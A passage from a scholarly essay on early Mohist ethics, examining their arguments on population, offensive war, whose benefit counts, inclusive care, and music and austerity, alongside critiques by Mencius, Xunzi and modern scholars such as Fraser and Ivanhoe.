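A more serious difficulty is that twenty and forty are the ages of men, while the number of births depends mostly on how many of her fertile years a woman spends married. A girl of fifteen who marries a man of forty can have as many children as if she had married a man of twenty, provided he lives long enough. The Mohists' calculation works only if women were also marrying late, and they give no figures for women apart from the legal age. If women did marry late, the loss would be large. A woman who gave birth every three years from fifteen to forty-five would have ten children, and one who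 started ten years later would have six or seven. That difference is still less than double, so the Mohists have not shown that early marriage would double the population in one generation. Earlier marriage would also produce the next generation sooner, which helps their case, though they do not mention it.

The Mohists also make the questionable assumption that men marry late by choice. *Marriage and Family in China*, a survey of traditional practice, describes the wealthy as generally marrying earlier and having more children. If this was already so in the Mohists' time, many poor men waited because they could not afford a household, and an order to marry at twenty would not have helped them. The Mohists point to a better remedy a few lines later, when they complain that rulers reduce their populations through heavy taxes and long campaigns.

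*War and Peace*, a chapter of translations with commentary on Chinese writings of the fourth century BCE, compares the Mohists' concern with that of early European demographers, who wanted people to be *able* to marry at the best age for having children. The sage-kings' law that the Mohists praise goes further and requires people to marry at that age. The law's effect on population would depend on deaths as well as births, but the Mohists do not account for the babies who would die in families too poor to feed them, or the girls who would die in childbirth at fifteen.

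### Aggressive war

In Book 17 the Mohists condemn aggression as a wrong far greater than murder. In the next two essays they argue that its losses outweigh its gains. Their most detailed list of losses is in Book 18, which the Chinese Text Project titles *Condemnation of Offensive War II*. Winter is too cold for a campaign and summer too hot. A spring campaign takes people away from the sowing and an autumn one from the harvest, and missing either season is enough to make countless people die of hunger and cold.

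Armies also lose arrows, banners, tents, armour and shields, which rot or break, along with great numbers of spears, swords and chariots. Fat oxen and horses come back lean or not at all. Soldiers die of sickness, or when supplies fail on the long roads. Sometimes an entire army is lost, and the spirits lose their worshippers.

The Mohists add figures in Book 19 (in the Chinese Text Project's *Book 5*). In Mei's translation, an expedition needs several hundred officers, several thousand common people and ten thousand soldiers and prisoners before it can set out. It lasts from several months to several years, during which officials neglect their offices, farmers their fields and women their looms. If a fifth of the equipment survives, that is better than anyone expects.

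These are round numbers rather than records, and "countless" appears far more often than any figure. But the kinds of loss are believable, and the point about the seasons is a good one. A farming state has no idle season fit for marching, so even an army that wins every battle leaves its own people with less food.

The Mohists argue that a ruler who accepts these losses for the sake of conquest gains land when what he lacks is people. To take a city with an inner wall of three *li* and an outer wall of seven (a *li* was about four hundred metres), he must lose at least thousands of lives, and perhaps tens of thousands. Mei's English has the widowed in place of the lower figure, but the Chinese refers only to the killed. The Mohists say he already has thousands of empty towns and too few people to live in them. Suppose he has two thousand empty towns and loses five thousand people to capture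 one more. He now has two thousand and one towns, and five thousand fewer people to put in them. In Book 19 the Mohists name the four most warlike states of the day, Qi, Jin, Chu and Yue, and say that even ten times their present populations could not use up what their land can produce.

In an online discussion, *Mohism and Maximizing*, one contributor reduces the Mohist argument against war to a short proof: wars are harmful, what is harmful is not beneficial, and people ought to do only what is beneficial, so they ought not to wage war. The proof is valid, but it assumes what a warlike ruler would dispute. He accepts that war has costs but thinks the gains are greater. The Mohists answer him by comparing the two, and they conclude that what he wins is worth less than what he loses.

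The strongest objection in Book 18 comes from rulers who point to successful conquests. They say that when the kings of Chu and Wu and the lords of Qi and Jin first received their states, none had a territory several hundred *li* across or a population of several hundred thousand. Through war, they say, these states have grown to several thousand *li* and several million people. (Mei's translation gives smaller starting figures than the Chinese text.) If this is true, it damages the argument about empty towns, because the conquerors gained more people than they lost.

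Mozi does not dispute the figures, but he compares war to a drug. If a doctor gave the same medicine to all the sick people in the world and four or five in every ten thousand got better, nobody would call it effective. A good son would not give it to his parents, nor a loyal minister to his ruler. In Book 19 the Mohists say that there were once more than ten thousand states and that conquest has left only four, as if a doctor had treated ten thousand patients and cured four. The destroyed states they name include Ju, a small eastern state between Yue and Qi, and Chen and Cai, which fell to their southern neighbours.

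The comparison is a good reply to anyone who recommends war as a general policy, but its odds are not quite the right ones. Patients who never took the drug are no evidence of whether it works, and many of the ten thousand states were presumably victims that attacked nobody. A ruler considering war needs to know what share of *aggressors* prospered. If a hundred states took up conquest and four survived, the odds would be only one in twenty-five. If ten did and four survived, the odds would be two in five, and an ambitious ruler might take the chance. The Mohists had no way to count the aggressors, and "ten thousand" was a round figure for a distant past.

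The objector in Book 18 sees something like this gap. He says that the states that perished did not know how to gather and use their people, whereas he does. The Mohists answer with two examples of aggressors who were as able as he could hope to be. In the first, King Helü of Wu drilled his troops for seven years, until they could march three hundred *li* in full armour before making camp, and he defeated the great state of Chu. His successor Fuchai beat Qi and Yue, but then grew proud, neglected his people and spent seven years on a terrace that he never finished. When his subjects were exhausted, the king of Yue destroyed him. The second example is Zhibo, the strongest of the six great ministers of Jin. He took over two rival houses and besieged a third. The remaining two reasoned that they would be next, joined the house under siege and crushed him.

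Two chosen cases are weak evidence of how often conquerors fail, but they explain why conquerors fail better than the drug comparison does. Victory makes a ruler careless at home and frightens his neighbours into combining against him. Yet Qin's conquests succeeded, perhaps two centuries after the Mohists wrote Book 18, so a ruler who asked only whether conquest could succeed would have been right to think that it might, although Qin's dynasty lasted only until 206 BCE.

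The Mohists did not condemn every attack. In Book 19 an opponent reminds them that Yu, Tang and King Wu, whom they revered as sages, had all made war. They reply that these wars were "punishment", not "attack". Heaven, they say, had ordered the sages to act and had announced its orders with signs such as a sun that rose at night and three days of blood rain. After the sums about granaries and sieges, a reader would expect them to argue instead that the tyrants were doing more harm than the wars to remove them. The distinction does not help much in practice either, because any invader can call his war a punishment.

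In *The Mozi and Just War Theory in Pre-Han Thought*, Fraser finds that the Mohists set such strict conditions for punitive war that a ruler could hardly ever meet them, so they would normally accept only defensive war.

The last opponent in Book 19 says that he already has enough gold and land, and fights only to win a name for righteousness and draw the other lords to him. The Mohists suggest that he pursue these aims with less loss by helping small states when large ones attack them, repairing their walls, and sending them grain and cloth when they run out. The other lords would wear themselves out in war while he stayed fresh, and people would come over to him of their own accord. If a ruler can get the same prize by helping his neighbours, even a war that made up for its losses would be a poor choice.

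The objection about millions of new subjects is harder to meet on the ruler's own terms. When Chu absorbed a town, the king could count the surviving inhabitants as new subjects. But they had been alive before the war, so the world gained no people and lost those who died on both sides. Fraser therefore emphasizes the Mohists' phrase "all under heaven". He argues that once the consequences for both sides count, war almost always wastes wealth, reduces population and disrupts order. In Book 19 the Mohists do include the victims, listing the grain that invaders cut down, the walls they demolish, and the old and weak people they kill. In Book 18 they mostly try to persuade the aggressor that he himself will lose.

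## Whose benefit counts: the state or the whole world

The Mohists may have dwelt on an aggressor's own losses because they thought a ruler's duty was to his own state, or because that was the argument he was most likely to listen to. Whose benefit counts usually makes no difference to what a ruler should do. A ruler who gives up collecting jade, for example, makes his own people better off and takes nothing from anyone else. The question matters when one state can gain at another's expense.

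### The case for the state

Philip J. Ivanhoe is the main source of the view that the Mohists cared about the good of the state. In *Confucian Moral Self Cultivation* (2000), he calls them "state consequentialists" who wanted people to maximise the state's overall material good, meaning its wealth, order and population. *Readings in Classical Chinese Philosophy* (2005), an anthology he edited with Bryan Van Norden, uses the same label.

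Much of the *Mozi* supports the view that the benefit that counts is the state's. The core essays advise rulers and officials, and they promise what rulers already wanted for their states. The third test of a doctrine is whether it benefits the state and the people. In Book 18, Mozi says that a ruler who sacrifices lives to capture an empty town is not serving the interest of his country.

*Consequentialism and the Possibility of a Confucian-Mohist Encounter* (Fang 2021) quotes a passage from Book 46 that supports Ivanhoe's reading even more strongly. The feudal lords treasure a famous jade, a famous pearl and a set of nine bronze tripods. Mozi asks whether these things can enrich the country, increase its people, bring order to its government and keep it at peace. They cannot, but righteousness can, so he calls righteousness the finest treasure in the world. He is judging righteousness by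 what it does for a country.

The political conditions of the time support the same conclusion. The Zhou king, who in theory ruled all the states, had lost control of them long before, and no one else governed them all. Anyone who wanted more wealth, people and order therefore had to produce them one state at a time.

### The benefit of all the world

In *The Philosophy of the Mozi* (2016), Chris Fraser rejects Ivanhoe's reading. He holds that for the Mohists right and wrong depend on what benefits all the people of the world, whom they thought of as one community, rather than a particular state.

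The Mohists' own formula supports the view that the benefit of the whole world counts. Books 15 and 16 (in the Chinese Text Project's *Book 4*) open, like the attack on music in Book 32, with the benevolent person's task of promoting the benefit of the world. The Chinese for "the world" is *tianxia*, literally "under Heaven". When someone asks Mozi in Book 15 what the world's harms are, he puts the attacks of states on one another first. A list of harms to a single state would include invasions of that state, but not its own successful invasions of others.

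Fraser also cites the Mohists' condemnation of attacks even when the attacker profits. In Book 18 Mozi grants that four or five states may have gained by war but says that it is still not the right way to act. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because his reason is that war is like a drug that cures almost nobody. A state consequentialist could accept that reason, since it shows only that conquest is unlikely to benefit a state.

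The argument in Book 17 is much better evidence. The Mohists start with a man who steals peaches and plums from an orchard, then move to one who steals dogs and pigs, one who takes a horse or an ox, and one who kills an innocent person for his clothes and sword. Each wrong is worse than the last because it injures the victim more. All these criminals profit, and the Mohists never suggest that they will eventually lose by it. Gentlemen condemn every one of them but praise a ruler who attacks a whole state. In the Chinese Text Project's *Condemnation of Offensive War I*, Mozi compares these gentlemen to someone who calls a little bitterness bitter and a lot of it sweet. The argument does not depend on the aggressor's losses, so it would apply even to a war that profited the aggressor.

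The plainest statement is in Book 15, where Mozi says that the feudal lords have "learned only to love their own states" and therefore do not hesitate to attack others. A ruler who cared only about the wealth, population and order of his own state would be acting exactly as state consequentialism requires, yet the Mohists treat this attitude as the cause of war. Ivanhoe's reading describes the Mohists' advice to rulers fairly well, but it can't be right about the standard behind it.

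Their "world" also included peoples outside the Chinese states. In the same essay Mozi praises the sage-king Yu for controlling the great floods, and lists tribes beyond the northern and southern borders among those who benefited.

The Mohists could still speak often of the state, because a ruler can do far more for his own people than for anyone else's. In Book 20 they add that a sage who can double one state's benefit could double the world's if he governed it. Van Norden's summary in *Mozi and Early Mohism* (2007) leaves out the state and gives Mozi's rule as "aim at maximizing benefits impartially". Tao Jiang tries to combine the two readings by supposing that the state expands until it covers everything under Heaven, which would end war because no other states would be left to fight. But the Mohists wanted small states to survive, and some of them went to defend cities in other states.

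Shang Yang, a minister of Qin in the fourth century BCE, was a real state consequentialist. Like Mozi, he wanted a rich, populous and orderly state, but he wanted it for the ruler of Qin, and he recommended farming and war as the means. One chapter of the *Book of Lord Shang*, a collection by him and his followers, advises Qin to attract farmers from neighbouring states with land, houses and three generations of exemption from taxes and service. The newcomers would grow the food while the natives of Qin fought. Each family that moved would increase Qin's population and reduce its enemy's, and the writer wants both. By the Mohists' standard, the move does good only if the family lives better or raises more children on its new land, because moving adds nobody to the world.

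### Inclusive care

The Mohists count everyone because of their doctrine of inclusive care. The full doctrine is that people should care for one another inclusively and benefit one another in their dealings. Fraser notes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that the care extends to everybody, but the benefits go to those with whom a person actually deals.

In Book 14 the Mohists argue for inclusive care by looking for the cause of disorder, as a doctor looks for the cause of an illness. A thief loves his own household and not others, so he steals from them to benefit his own. Ministers disturb other houses and lords attack other states for the same reason. Another example is sons who love themselves and not their fathers. The Mohists ask who would steal or invade if everyone regarded other people's households and states as their own.

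Book 16 gives a more abstract version of the argument. The Mohists say that the world's great harms come from people who hate and injure others, an attitude they call "exclusion" (*bie*). They argue that its opposite, inclusion, produces the world's great benefits, and conclude that exclusion is wrong and inclusion right.

The school seems to have reached the full doctrine by stages. Defoort (2005), in *The Growing Scope of Jian 兼*, points out that the words *jian ai* occur together only once in the three essays with that title, Books 14 to 16. She finds that the moral demand grows from one essay to the next. Helping the weak and poor without expecting anything in return is absent from Book 14 and clearest in Book 16. Ding Weixiang argues for the opposite development, from a radical ideal to a milder one that relied on reciprocity. Defoort's order is more convincing, because the Mohists answer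 no objections in Book 14 and five in Book 16, which suggests that they had been defending the doctrine for some time by then.

The argument's first step is weak, because people do not cause harm only through lack of care. A ruler may attack because he wrongly believes that his neighbour is about to attack him. Equal care would not end theft either, since a loaf of bread does a starving man more good than it does a rich one. A reader commenting on *Loy on inclusive care and partial virtue*, a post on the Chinese philosophy blog Warp, Weft, and Way, remarks that the starving should sometimes steal bread if everyone is owed equal concern.

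The conclusion of the Mohists' argument against exclusion also goes further than their evidence. By "exclusion" they mean hating and injuring others, or disregarding them altogether. Fraser points out that they never seriously consider a person who cares about everyone to some degree but more about those close to him. Their argument shows that people should have some concern for strangers, but not that this concern must equal their concern for those close to them.

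A Mohist might reply that even mild favouritism leads to war. Suppose a lord counts his own people's gains double, and a raid would bring home three granaries of millet and destroy five of his neighbour's. He counts six against five and attacks, whereas a lord who counted everyone equally would not. This reply works against a lord who weighs his neighbours' losses against his own people's gains, but not against one who refuses to rob anybody and favours his own people only in what he gives. Such a lord would keep the peace just as well, and his attitude is much easier to adopt.

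Loy objects that the Mohists' diagnosis doesn't fit family virtues. If a bad son is one who injures his father to benefit himself, then a son who never harms his father is a good one, even if he treats him only as politely as he would any old man in the street. The blog post replies that the Mohists describe bad sons this way only in Book 14. Book 15 avoids the mistake by saying only that fathers and sons who do not care for each other are not loving and filial. This reply answers the objection for Book 15 but leaves open how equal care would produce a son's special devotion.

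### The choice of a caretaker

Some gentlemen conceded that inclusive care was good but doubted that anyone could use it. In Book 16 Mozi answers them with two imaginary men. The exclusive man says that he could not look after a friend as he looks after himself, or his friend's parents as his own. He does not feed a hungry friend or bury a dead one. The inclusive man says and does the opposite. Mozi assumes that both men always keep their word.

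Mozi imagines someone leaving for a battle that he may not survive, or going as an envoy to a distant state without knowing whether he will return. He must leave his family with either the inclusive man or the exclusive man. Mozi says that nobody, not even an opponent of inclusive care, is foolish enough to choose the exclusive man. He concludes that such opponents reject in words what they choose in practice. He tells a similar story about two rulers in a year of plague, when people must decide which ruler to follow.

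The story shows that people want those around them to be inclusive, but not that the traveller must be inclusive himself, since a man may want honest shopkeepers and still cheat them. Fraser explains that the Mohists missed this because they thought of the traveller as choosing a way of life for a whole society, so that by wanting inclusive care from others he accepted it as a rule for himself. Someone who does not share this assumption can want inclusive care from others without giving it, which may be unfair but is not a contradiction.

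The exclusive man is also far worse than most people's friends. A fairer test would add a third candidate, who loves his own children most but is loyal to his friends. Suppose that in a famine the caretaker has ten bowls of millet a day to feed his own two children, the traveller's two, and sixteen starving neighbours. An impartial caretaker gives each of the twenty half a bowl. The loyal friend gives each of the four children a full bowl and divides the other six among the neighbours. A traveller who thinks only of his family will choose the loyal friend.

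Mozi's wording partly avoids this difficulty, because his inclusive man promises only to treat his friend as himself and his friend's parents as his own. But this means the story recommends loyalty to friends rather than care for the world. The inclusive ruler likewise puts his own people before himself. On their own, the two stories fit Ivanhoe's reading about as well as Fraser's.

In *Virtue Ethics and Consequentialism in Early Chinese Philosophy* (2007), Van Norden examines both stories, along with the Mohists' arguments from historical precedent, filial piety and practicality, and concludes that the Confucian view of graded love is better justified. A reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that he leaves out the most important argument, that exclusion harms society. The objection is fair, although that argument does not establish *equal* care either.

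Mozi uses an argument about filial piety to answer critics who feared that inclusive care would be bad for one's own parents. A good son, he says, wants other people to benefit his parents, and he can bring this about by benefiting theirs first. Mozi quotes an old poem in which someone receives a peach and gives back a plum. The argument gives a sensible reason to benefit neighbours, but people in a distant state will never return the favour, so it supports care for a much smaller group than the whole world.

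When critics object that the doctrine is too hard, Mozi replies that rulers have got people to do harder things. King Ling of Chu liked slender waists, and his courtiers ate one meal a day until they had to hold on to the wall to stand. King Goujian of Yue set fire to a boat to test his soldiers, and many died in the flames. If a ruler encouraged inclusive care with praise and rewards, Mozi says, people would take to it as naturally as water runs downhill. The examples show that rulers can change what people do, but not that they can change what people value. A courtier can starve himself for the king's favour without admiring thin waists, and people may act generously for a ruler's rewards without becoming more generous.

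### Equal care and unequal treatment

In Book 15 Mozi explains inclusive care as regarding other people's states, houses and persons as one's own. In their examples, the Mohists want people to stop attacking and robbing one another, to be good sons and good rulers, to help their neighbours, and to look after orphans and old people who have no family. This is far less extreme than a literal reading of Mozi's explanation, which would give a father with a single bowl of rice no more reason to feed his own hungry child than a neighbour's.

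The later Mohists had a way to reconcile the principle with the examples. Fragments in Book 44, the *Greater Choosing*, tell people to care equally for everyone but to benefit some more than others, according to their relationships. Kim (2025), in *Human Value in the Later Mohist Texts*, interprets this care as a positive attitude that includes a desire to benefit its object, with less affection than the English word "love" suggests. The Mohists extend it even to past and future generations, so it cannot require equal benefits for all. Kim also thinks they exclude robbers from this care.

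A minister can spend his life on the granaries of one small state and still believe that the benefit of the world is the final standard. Similarly, lifeguards on a long beach each watch their own stretch of water because more people survive that way, though they do not think swimmers elsewhere matter less. If a lifeguard's own stretch is empty and someone is drowning in the next one, she goes to help.

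A family, however, is more than a convenient way of dividing up work. Most sons would be uneasy at the thought that they look after their fathers because the world runs better when each son does so. Fraser can answer that a son's devotion is part of order, not just a means to it. The later formula in Book 44 also does not settle how unequally people may be treated. A lord with full granaries who ignored a famine next door could claim to care equally for the starving and merely to benefit his own people more. Book 44 is probably more than a century later than the earliest essays, so scholars can reasonably doubt that the first Mohists distinguished caring from benefiting in this way.

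### Mencius on profit

Mencius was the only ancient critic who targeted inclusive care. Other opponents complained mostly about the Mohists' austerity, their plain funerals and their hostility to music. The *Mencius* opens with a conversation that readers often take as an attack on the Mohists' whole way of thinking. King Hui of Liang (r. 370–319 BCE) greets Mencius by saying that, having come so far, he must have some way to benefit the state. Mencius asks why the king must speak of benefit, the Mohists' own word, when he could speak of benevolence and righteousness.

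Mencius warns that if the king asks how to benefit his state, his officers will ask how to benefit their houses, and the common people how to benefit themselves. In a state with ten thousand chariots, the man who murders the ruler will come from a house with a thousand. That man will already have a tenth of what the ruler has, but it will not satisfy him.

The Mohists could accept nearly all of Mencius's warning to King Hui. In Book 14 they too blame disorder on lords who love only their states, ministers who love only their houses and individuals who love only themselves. King Hui asked what would benefit his own state, which is Shang Yang's question and not theirs. But the warning does count against the way they talked to rulers. When they tried to convince an aggressor that he would lose more than he gained by war, they encouraged him to think in the terms that Mencius considered dangerous.

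Fang argues that Mencius objects to talking about benefit, not to benefit itself, since his case against such talk is that it leads to murder and endangers the state. Mencius also recommends humane government by describing its results, such as light taxes, well-tilled fields and families with enough food to survive a bad year. A Mohist would approve of all of them. On Fang's reading, a king who took the advice would still pursue benefit, but indirectly, as a "shrewd" utilitarian instead of a naive one.

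### The charge of denying one's father

Mencius's harshest remark is in a passage about the two doctrines that he says fill the world. In Van Norden's translation, reproduced in Warp, Weft, and Way's *Episode 28 of This Is the Way*, he says that Yang Zhu is "for oneself", which is to have no ruler, and that Mozi teaches "impartial caring", which is to have no father. He calls people without a father or a ruler animals.

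Mencius's charge is wrong as a report of what the Mohists taught. They count unfilial sons among the world's harms in all three essays on inclusive care, and they end Book 16 by promising that anyone who practises it will be a filial son and a kind father. Mencius's objection is stronger if he means that a son who regards every old man as he regards his father no longer has a father in the usual sense. The formula in Book 44 answers that objection if equal care is a judgement about how much people matter and not a feeling.

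Mencius argued the point with a Mohist, Yi Zhi, who wanted to meet him. Mencius had heard that Yi Zhi gave his parents lavish funerals, although Mohists favoured plain ones, and asked through a go-between how Yi Zhi could treat his parents in a way he despised. Yi Zhi replied that care has no degrees but that in practice it begins with one's parents. Mencius asked whether he really believed that a man loves his brother's child no more than a neighbour's baby. He said that Heaven gives things one root and that Yi Zhi had two.

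Mencius went on to imagine how burial began. In ancient times some people threw their dead parents into a ditch. Passing by later, they saw foxes eating the bodies and flies swarming on them, and sweat broke out on their foreheads. They had not sweated for other people to see. They went home for baskets and spades and covered the bodies. When Yi Zhi heard this, he was silent for a while and then said that Mencius had taught him something.

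According to Warp, Weft, and Way's *Normative Theory in the Mencius*, readers often take the argument to be that natural love for parents rules out inclusive care. The story shows only that people feel horror at the sight of their parents' bodies. The Mohists could agree, since they too wanted people to bury their dead. The story doesn't show that lavish burial is right, or that a stranger's parents matter less. The question about the nephew is harder to answer. If Yi Zhi begins with his parents only because that is an efficient way to help everyone, his reason is strangely remote from what a son feels. If he begins with them because he loves them more, his care has degrees after all. By separating care from affection, the later Mohists could say that he loves his parents more and still believes that everyone's welfare matters equally.

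### How close the two schools were

Fang concludes that Mohists and Confucians differ much less over benefit and righteousness than most readers suppose, and that both judge conduct by its outcome. He finds the Mohist idea of mutual benefit in Mencius's account of ruler and people, where each side gains by treating the other well. In that account, subjects resent a king's concerts and hunts when they are miserable, but enjoy hearing of them when he shares his enjoyment with them. Fang traces the later Confucian hostility to calculating benefit partly to Dong Zhongshu, a scholar of the second century BCE.

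Manyul Im also finds that Mencius and the Mohists share goals, including peace and general prosperity, but he thinks they disagree about how to reach them. The Mohists want gentlemen to aim at the greatest benefit, while Mencius wants them to aim at being filial and righteous and expects the benefit to follow. Van Norden (2013) points out that Im admits filial piety has value for Mencius apart from its results. This counts against Fang too, because someone who thinks righteousness always brings benefit may still think it right for some other reason.

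The two views differ when doing right does not bring benefit. Mencius says that none of the sages he admired most would have killed one innocent person to gain the whole world. If he meant it, he did not judge every act by its outcome, however closely his picture of a well-governed state resembled the Mohists'.

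## Why pleasure is left out, and whether preference replaced it

Ancient critics of Mohist austerity thought the Mohists' list of goods left out too much of what makes life worth living. The list omitted music, fine cooking and handsome buildings, although the Mohists knew that people enjoy them.

### The case against music

At the start of Book 32, in the Chinese Text Project's edition, Mozi grants that bells, drums, zithers and pipes sound pleasant, that carvings are beautiful, that roast meat tastes good, and that tall towers and quiet villas are comfortable. He condemns these things because the sage-kings did not pursue them and because they do not benefit the people. The essay's title mentions only music, but Mozi is attacking a whole style of court life.

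The Mohists then describe what a concert takes from the people and the government. The ruler has to tax the people heavily for the instruments. He also needs players, because a great bell that nobody strikes gives no more pleasure than a cauldron turned upside down. The old and the very young lack the hearing and strength to play, so he has to take men from ploughing and women from weaving while they are in their prime. He does not enjoy listening alone, so he also needs an audience, which draws gentlemen away from governing or common people away from their work.

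Dancers cost even more. Lord Kang of Qi (r. 404–379 BCE) kept dancers who were not allowed to wear coarse cloth or eat husks, because thin, shabby dancers are no pleasure to watch. They ate good grain and meat and wore embroidered silk, but produced nothing. The writer treats Lord Kang as a figure of the past, so this essay probably dates from after Mozi's death.

Much of this is a fair complaint about a court orchestra, since a ruler who keeps healthy adults out of the fields to play for him reduces the harvest. But the Mohists overreach when they go through the occupations, as in the essays on fatalism, and claim that rulers, officials, farmers and weavers who love music will be unable to do their jobs. A farmer can sing while he weeds, and a weaver can hear the pipes at a festival and be back at her loom the next morning.

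### Whether the Mohists could still be hedonists

A hedonist could condemn court concerts too. Suppose a concert delights a lord and fifty guests for an evening, but to provide it he takes a tenth of the winter grain from a hundred families. A hedonist would weigh the delight against the hunger and tell him to stop. Wu and Ebrahimi Afrouzi report in *Is Mohism Really Li-Promotionalism?* that the philosopher Hu Shi (1891–1962) took the Mohists' ultimate standard to be "the greatest happiness of the greatest number". If Hu was right, the Mohists objected to music only because the harm of providing it outweighed the pleasure.

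The opening of Book 32 gives this defence some support. The Mohists write that the benevolent do not pursue what delights the eyes and ears when doing so takes away the people's means of food and clothing. They could be objecting only to the deprivation, not to the pleasure.

Mozi's objection to bells cannot be only that they are expensive, because the sage-kings also taxed the people heavily for boats and carts, and the people paid without complaint. He says that he would not dare to condemn musical instruments if they benefited people as boats and carts do. But instruments do give their hearers pleasure. A hedonist who condemned them would have to count that pleasure and argue that it was too small. The Mohists never count it. Even when they imagine common people at the lord's concert, they mention the work these people miss but not their enjoyment. They conclude that taxing people for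 bells and drums does nothing to promote the benefit of the world, which would be false if pleasure were a benefit.

Relieving suffering explains only some of the goods the Mohists wanted. It explains food and clothing fairly well, since hunger, cold and exhaustion hurt, but not why they wanted a large population or why they counted a minister's loyalty as part of order. A hedonist interpretation based on pain alone would also need a reason why pains matter and pleasures do not, and the Mohists give none.

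The Mohists also overlook the relief from exhaustion that music might bring. They count exhaustion among the people's three hardships, yet they ask only whether bells and pipes can provide food and clothing. In Book 7 (the Chinese Text Project's *Threefold Argument*), Cheng Fan defends music as a form of rest. He says that feudal lords who were tired of governing used to rest with bells and drums, and officials with pipes and zithers. Farmers ploughed in spring, weeded in summer, harvested in autumn and stored the grain in winter, and then made music on clay jars. He compares forbidding this to keeping a horse always in harness or a bow always strung, and doubts that any creature of flesh and blood could stand it.

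Mozi answers that Yao and Shun lived in thatched huts and had some music, and that Tang, King Wu and King Cheng each added new pieces and governed less well than the kings before them. He concludes that music is no way to govern the world. But Cheng Fan had argued that tired people need to rest, not that music was a way to govern. A decline over several dynasties is also poor evidence against playing clay jars, since much besides the music must have changed in that time. When Cheng Fan points out that the sage-kings did have music, Mozi says they had so little that it amounts to none.

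The Mohists therefore leave pleasure out of benefit, but they need not have thought it worthless. In *Austerity in Mohist Ethics*, Kim points out that someone can admit ornamental things are good and still hold that people should not pursue them. A father, for example, may find sweets delicious but keep none in the house. This view would fit Mozi's remarks about what the eyes and ears know. Whether or not the Mohists valued pleasure, pleasing people does not count in a ruler's favor under their test.

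### Joy, sorrow and what music is for

Mozi is harsher in the dialogues. In Book 47 (the Chinese Text Project's *Esteem for Righteousness*), he says that a person who wants to be a sage should think when silent, teach when speaking and work when acting. Such a person must replace pleasure, anger, joy, sorrow, love and hate with benevolence and righteousness, and their hands, feet, mouth, nose and ears should be devoted to righteousness.

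A hedonist would hardly choose these words, but they don't show that Mozi saw no value in pleasure. A judge may put aside pity and anger during a trial because they would cloud his judgement, without thinking that a life free of feeling would be a good one. Mei translates Mozi's word for the six feelings as "peculiarities", but it more probably means biases, so Mozi may have this kind of distortion in mind. His list also includes love, *ai*, the word he uses for inclusive care. He can hardly want a sage to stop caring about people, so here he must mean favouritism.

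Still, Mozi does not add, as a hedonist would, that the sage's labours make other people happier. Nor does he say when the sage may stop working. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Fraser quotes the advice as a sign of how one-sided and burdensome Mohist morality can seem. That description is reasonable, since the advice devotes every waking hour to duty.

In Book 48 (the Chinese Text Project's *Gong Meng*), Mozi asks a Confucian why people make music. The man's answer can mean either "music is for the sake of music" or "music is for the sake of joy", because the same Chinese character means both "music" and "joy". Mozi replies that this is no answer, because saying that music is for music is like saying that houses are for houses. A proper answer to why people build houses would be that they keep out the cold in winter and the heat in summer, and keep men and women apart.

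If the Confucian meant joy, he gave the reason a hedonist would give, and Mozi either missed the pun or did not accept joy as a purpose. Kim thinks the man meant music for its own sake, because otherwise his answer would not be like the one about houses. In that case Mozi is only asking for a further purpose, but no one can keep supplying purposes forever. People build houses to keep warm, and someone could ask why they want to be warm. The Mohists stop at warmth, or at wealth, population and order, and Mozi does not explain why the Confucian may not stop at music.

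### The complaint that the Mohists wanted too little

Xunzi, a Confucian of the third century BCE, opened his essay defending music with the same pun. In the Chinese passage that Warp, Weft, and Way's *Episode 31 of This Is the Way* sets beside Book 32, he says that music is joy, which people cannot do without, and that joy has to come out in sound and movement. He argues that this outlet needs guidance, and that the early kings composed their music to provide it. He says that a ruler and his ministers become harmonious and respectful when they listen together in the ancestral temple, and that fathers and sons grow closer when they listen together at home. He also says that solemn music unites the people, which makes their armies strong and their walls secure.

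This reply is damaging because Xunzi accepts order as a test. The Mohists had asked whether striking bells could stop the strong from plundering the weak, and they thought it obvious that it could not. That is obvious for a single concert, but Xunzi is talking about habits that people acquire over years of ceremonies, and one evening's music would neither confirm nor refute his claim. Both sides relied on stories about ancient kings, so neither had good evidence.

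Xunzi's best-known remark about Mozi is that he "was blinkered by utility and did not recognize adornment", as translated in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The word for adornment, *wen*, also covers refinement and culture. Xunzi thought that Mozi saw one side of life clearly and mistook it for the whole.

Xunzi also denied that people had to be so frugal. In Book 10 of the *Xunzi* he calls scarcity Mozi's private worry, not a misfortune shared by the whole world. With good management, he says, the land can give two harvests a year, and there is more than enough to feed and clothe everyone. He also argues that a ruler who lives like a pauper will make his state poorer. Such a ruler cannot satisfy anyone's desires, so he has no rewards to offer, and capable people will not work for him.

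Fraser calls Xunzi a friend of the aristocracy, and two harvests a year would have done little for a family whose grain had gone in taxes. But Xunzi's argument about rewards is awkward for the Mohists, who wanted rulers to attract worthy officials with high rank and generous salaries. If a salary can buy nothing beyond plain food and warm clothes, few people will work harder for a larger one.

The critic whose essay ends the *Zhuangzi* thinks Mohist austerity is more than people can bear. He respects the old ideal of restraint but says, in Legge's translation, that Mozi and his disciple Qin Guli carried it to excess. Mozi alone, he says, would have "no singing during life" and no mourning dress after death. He describes later Mohists who wore rough clothes and worked day and night until they had no flesh on their calves and no hair on their shins. Mozi might be able to live like this, he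 says, but the rest of the world could not, and a teacher who goes against the hearts of everyone is far from the way of a true king.

This charge is serious by the Mohists' own standards, because they tested a doctrine by what happens when a government puts it into practice. If most people hate a doctrine, they will evade it and the benefits will not follow. The Mohists could answer, as they did about inclusive care, that kings had already got their subjects to do harder things. But their examples were courtiers and soldiers whom the king could watch, and a ruler would find it much harder to stop farmers from singing.

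Fraser's own criticism covers both ancient complaints. He argues that the Mohists had an "excessively narrow" idea of welfare, little more than material sufficiency and peaceful social relations. They mostly dismissed beauty, paid little attention to individual happiness, and overlooked the fulfilment of exercising a skill one has worked to acquire, which Confucians and Daoists both prized. He suggests this may explain the self-sacrifice that the critic in the *Zhuangzi* describes. If a man's welfare is complete once he is fed, clothed and safe, he has little worthwhile left to do except help others. The Mohists would also find it hard to inspire anyone, because they asked people to work for a world without many of the things people value.

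Fraser calls Mohism "a refugee ethic" and makes allowance for hard times, since a family short of food in spring has no use for musical bells. But he objects that the Mohists never considered what music might add to people's lives in a richer and more equal society.

### Whether there is a stopping point above need

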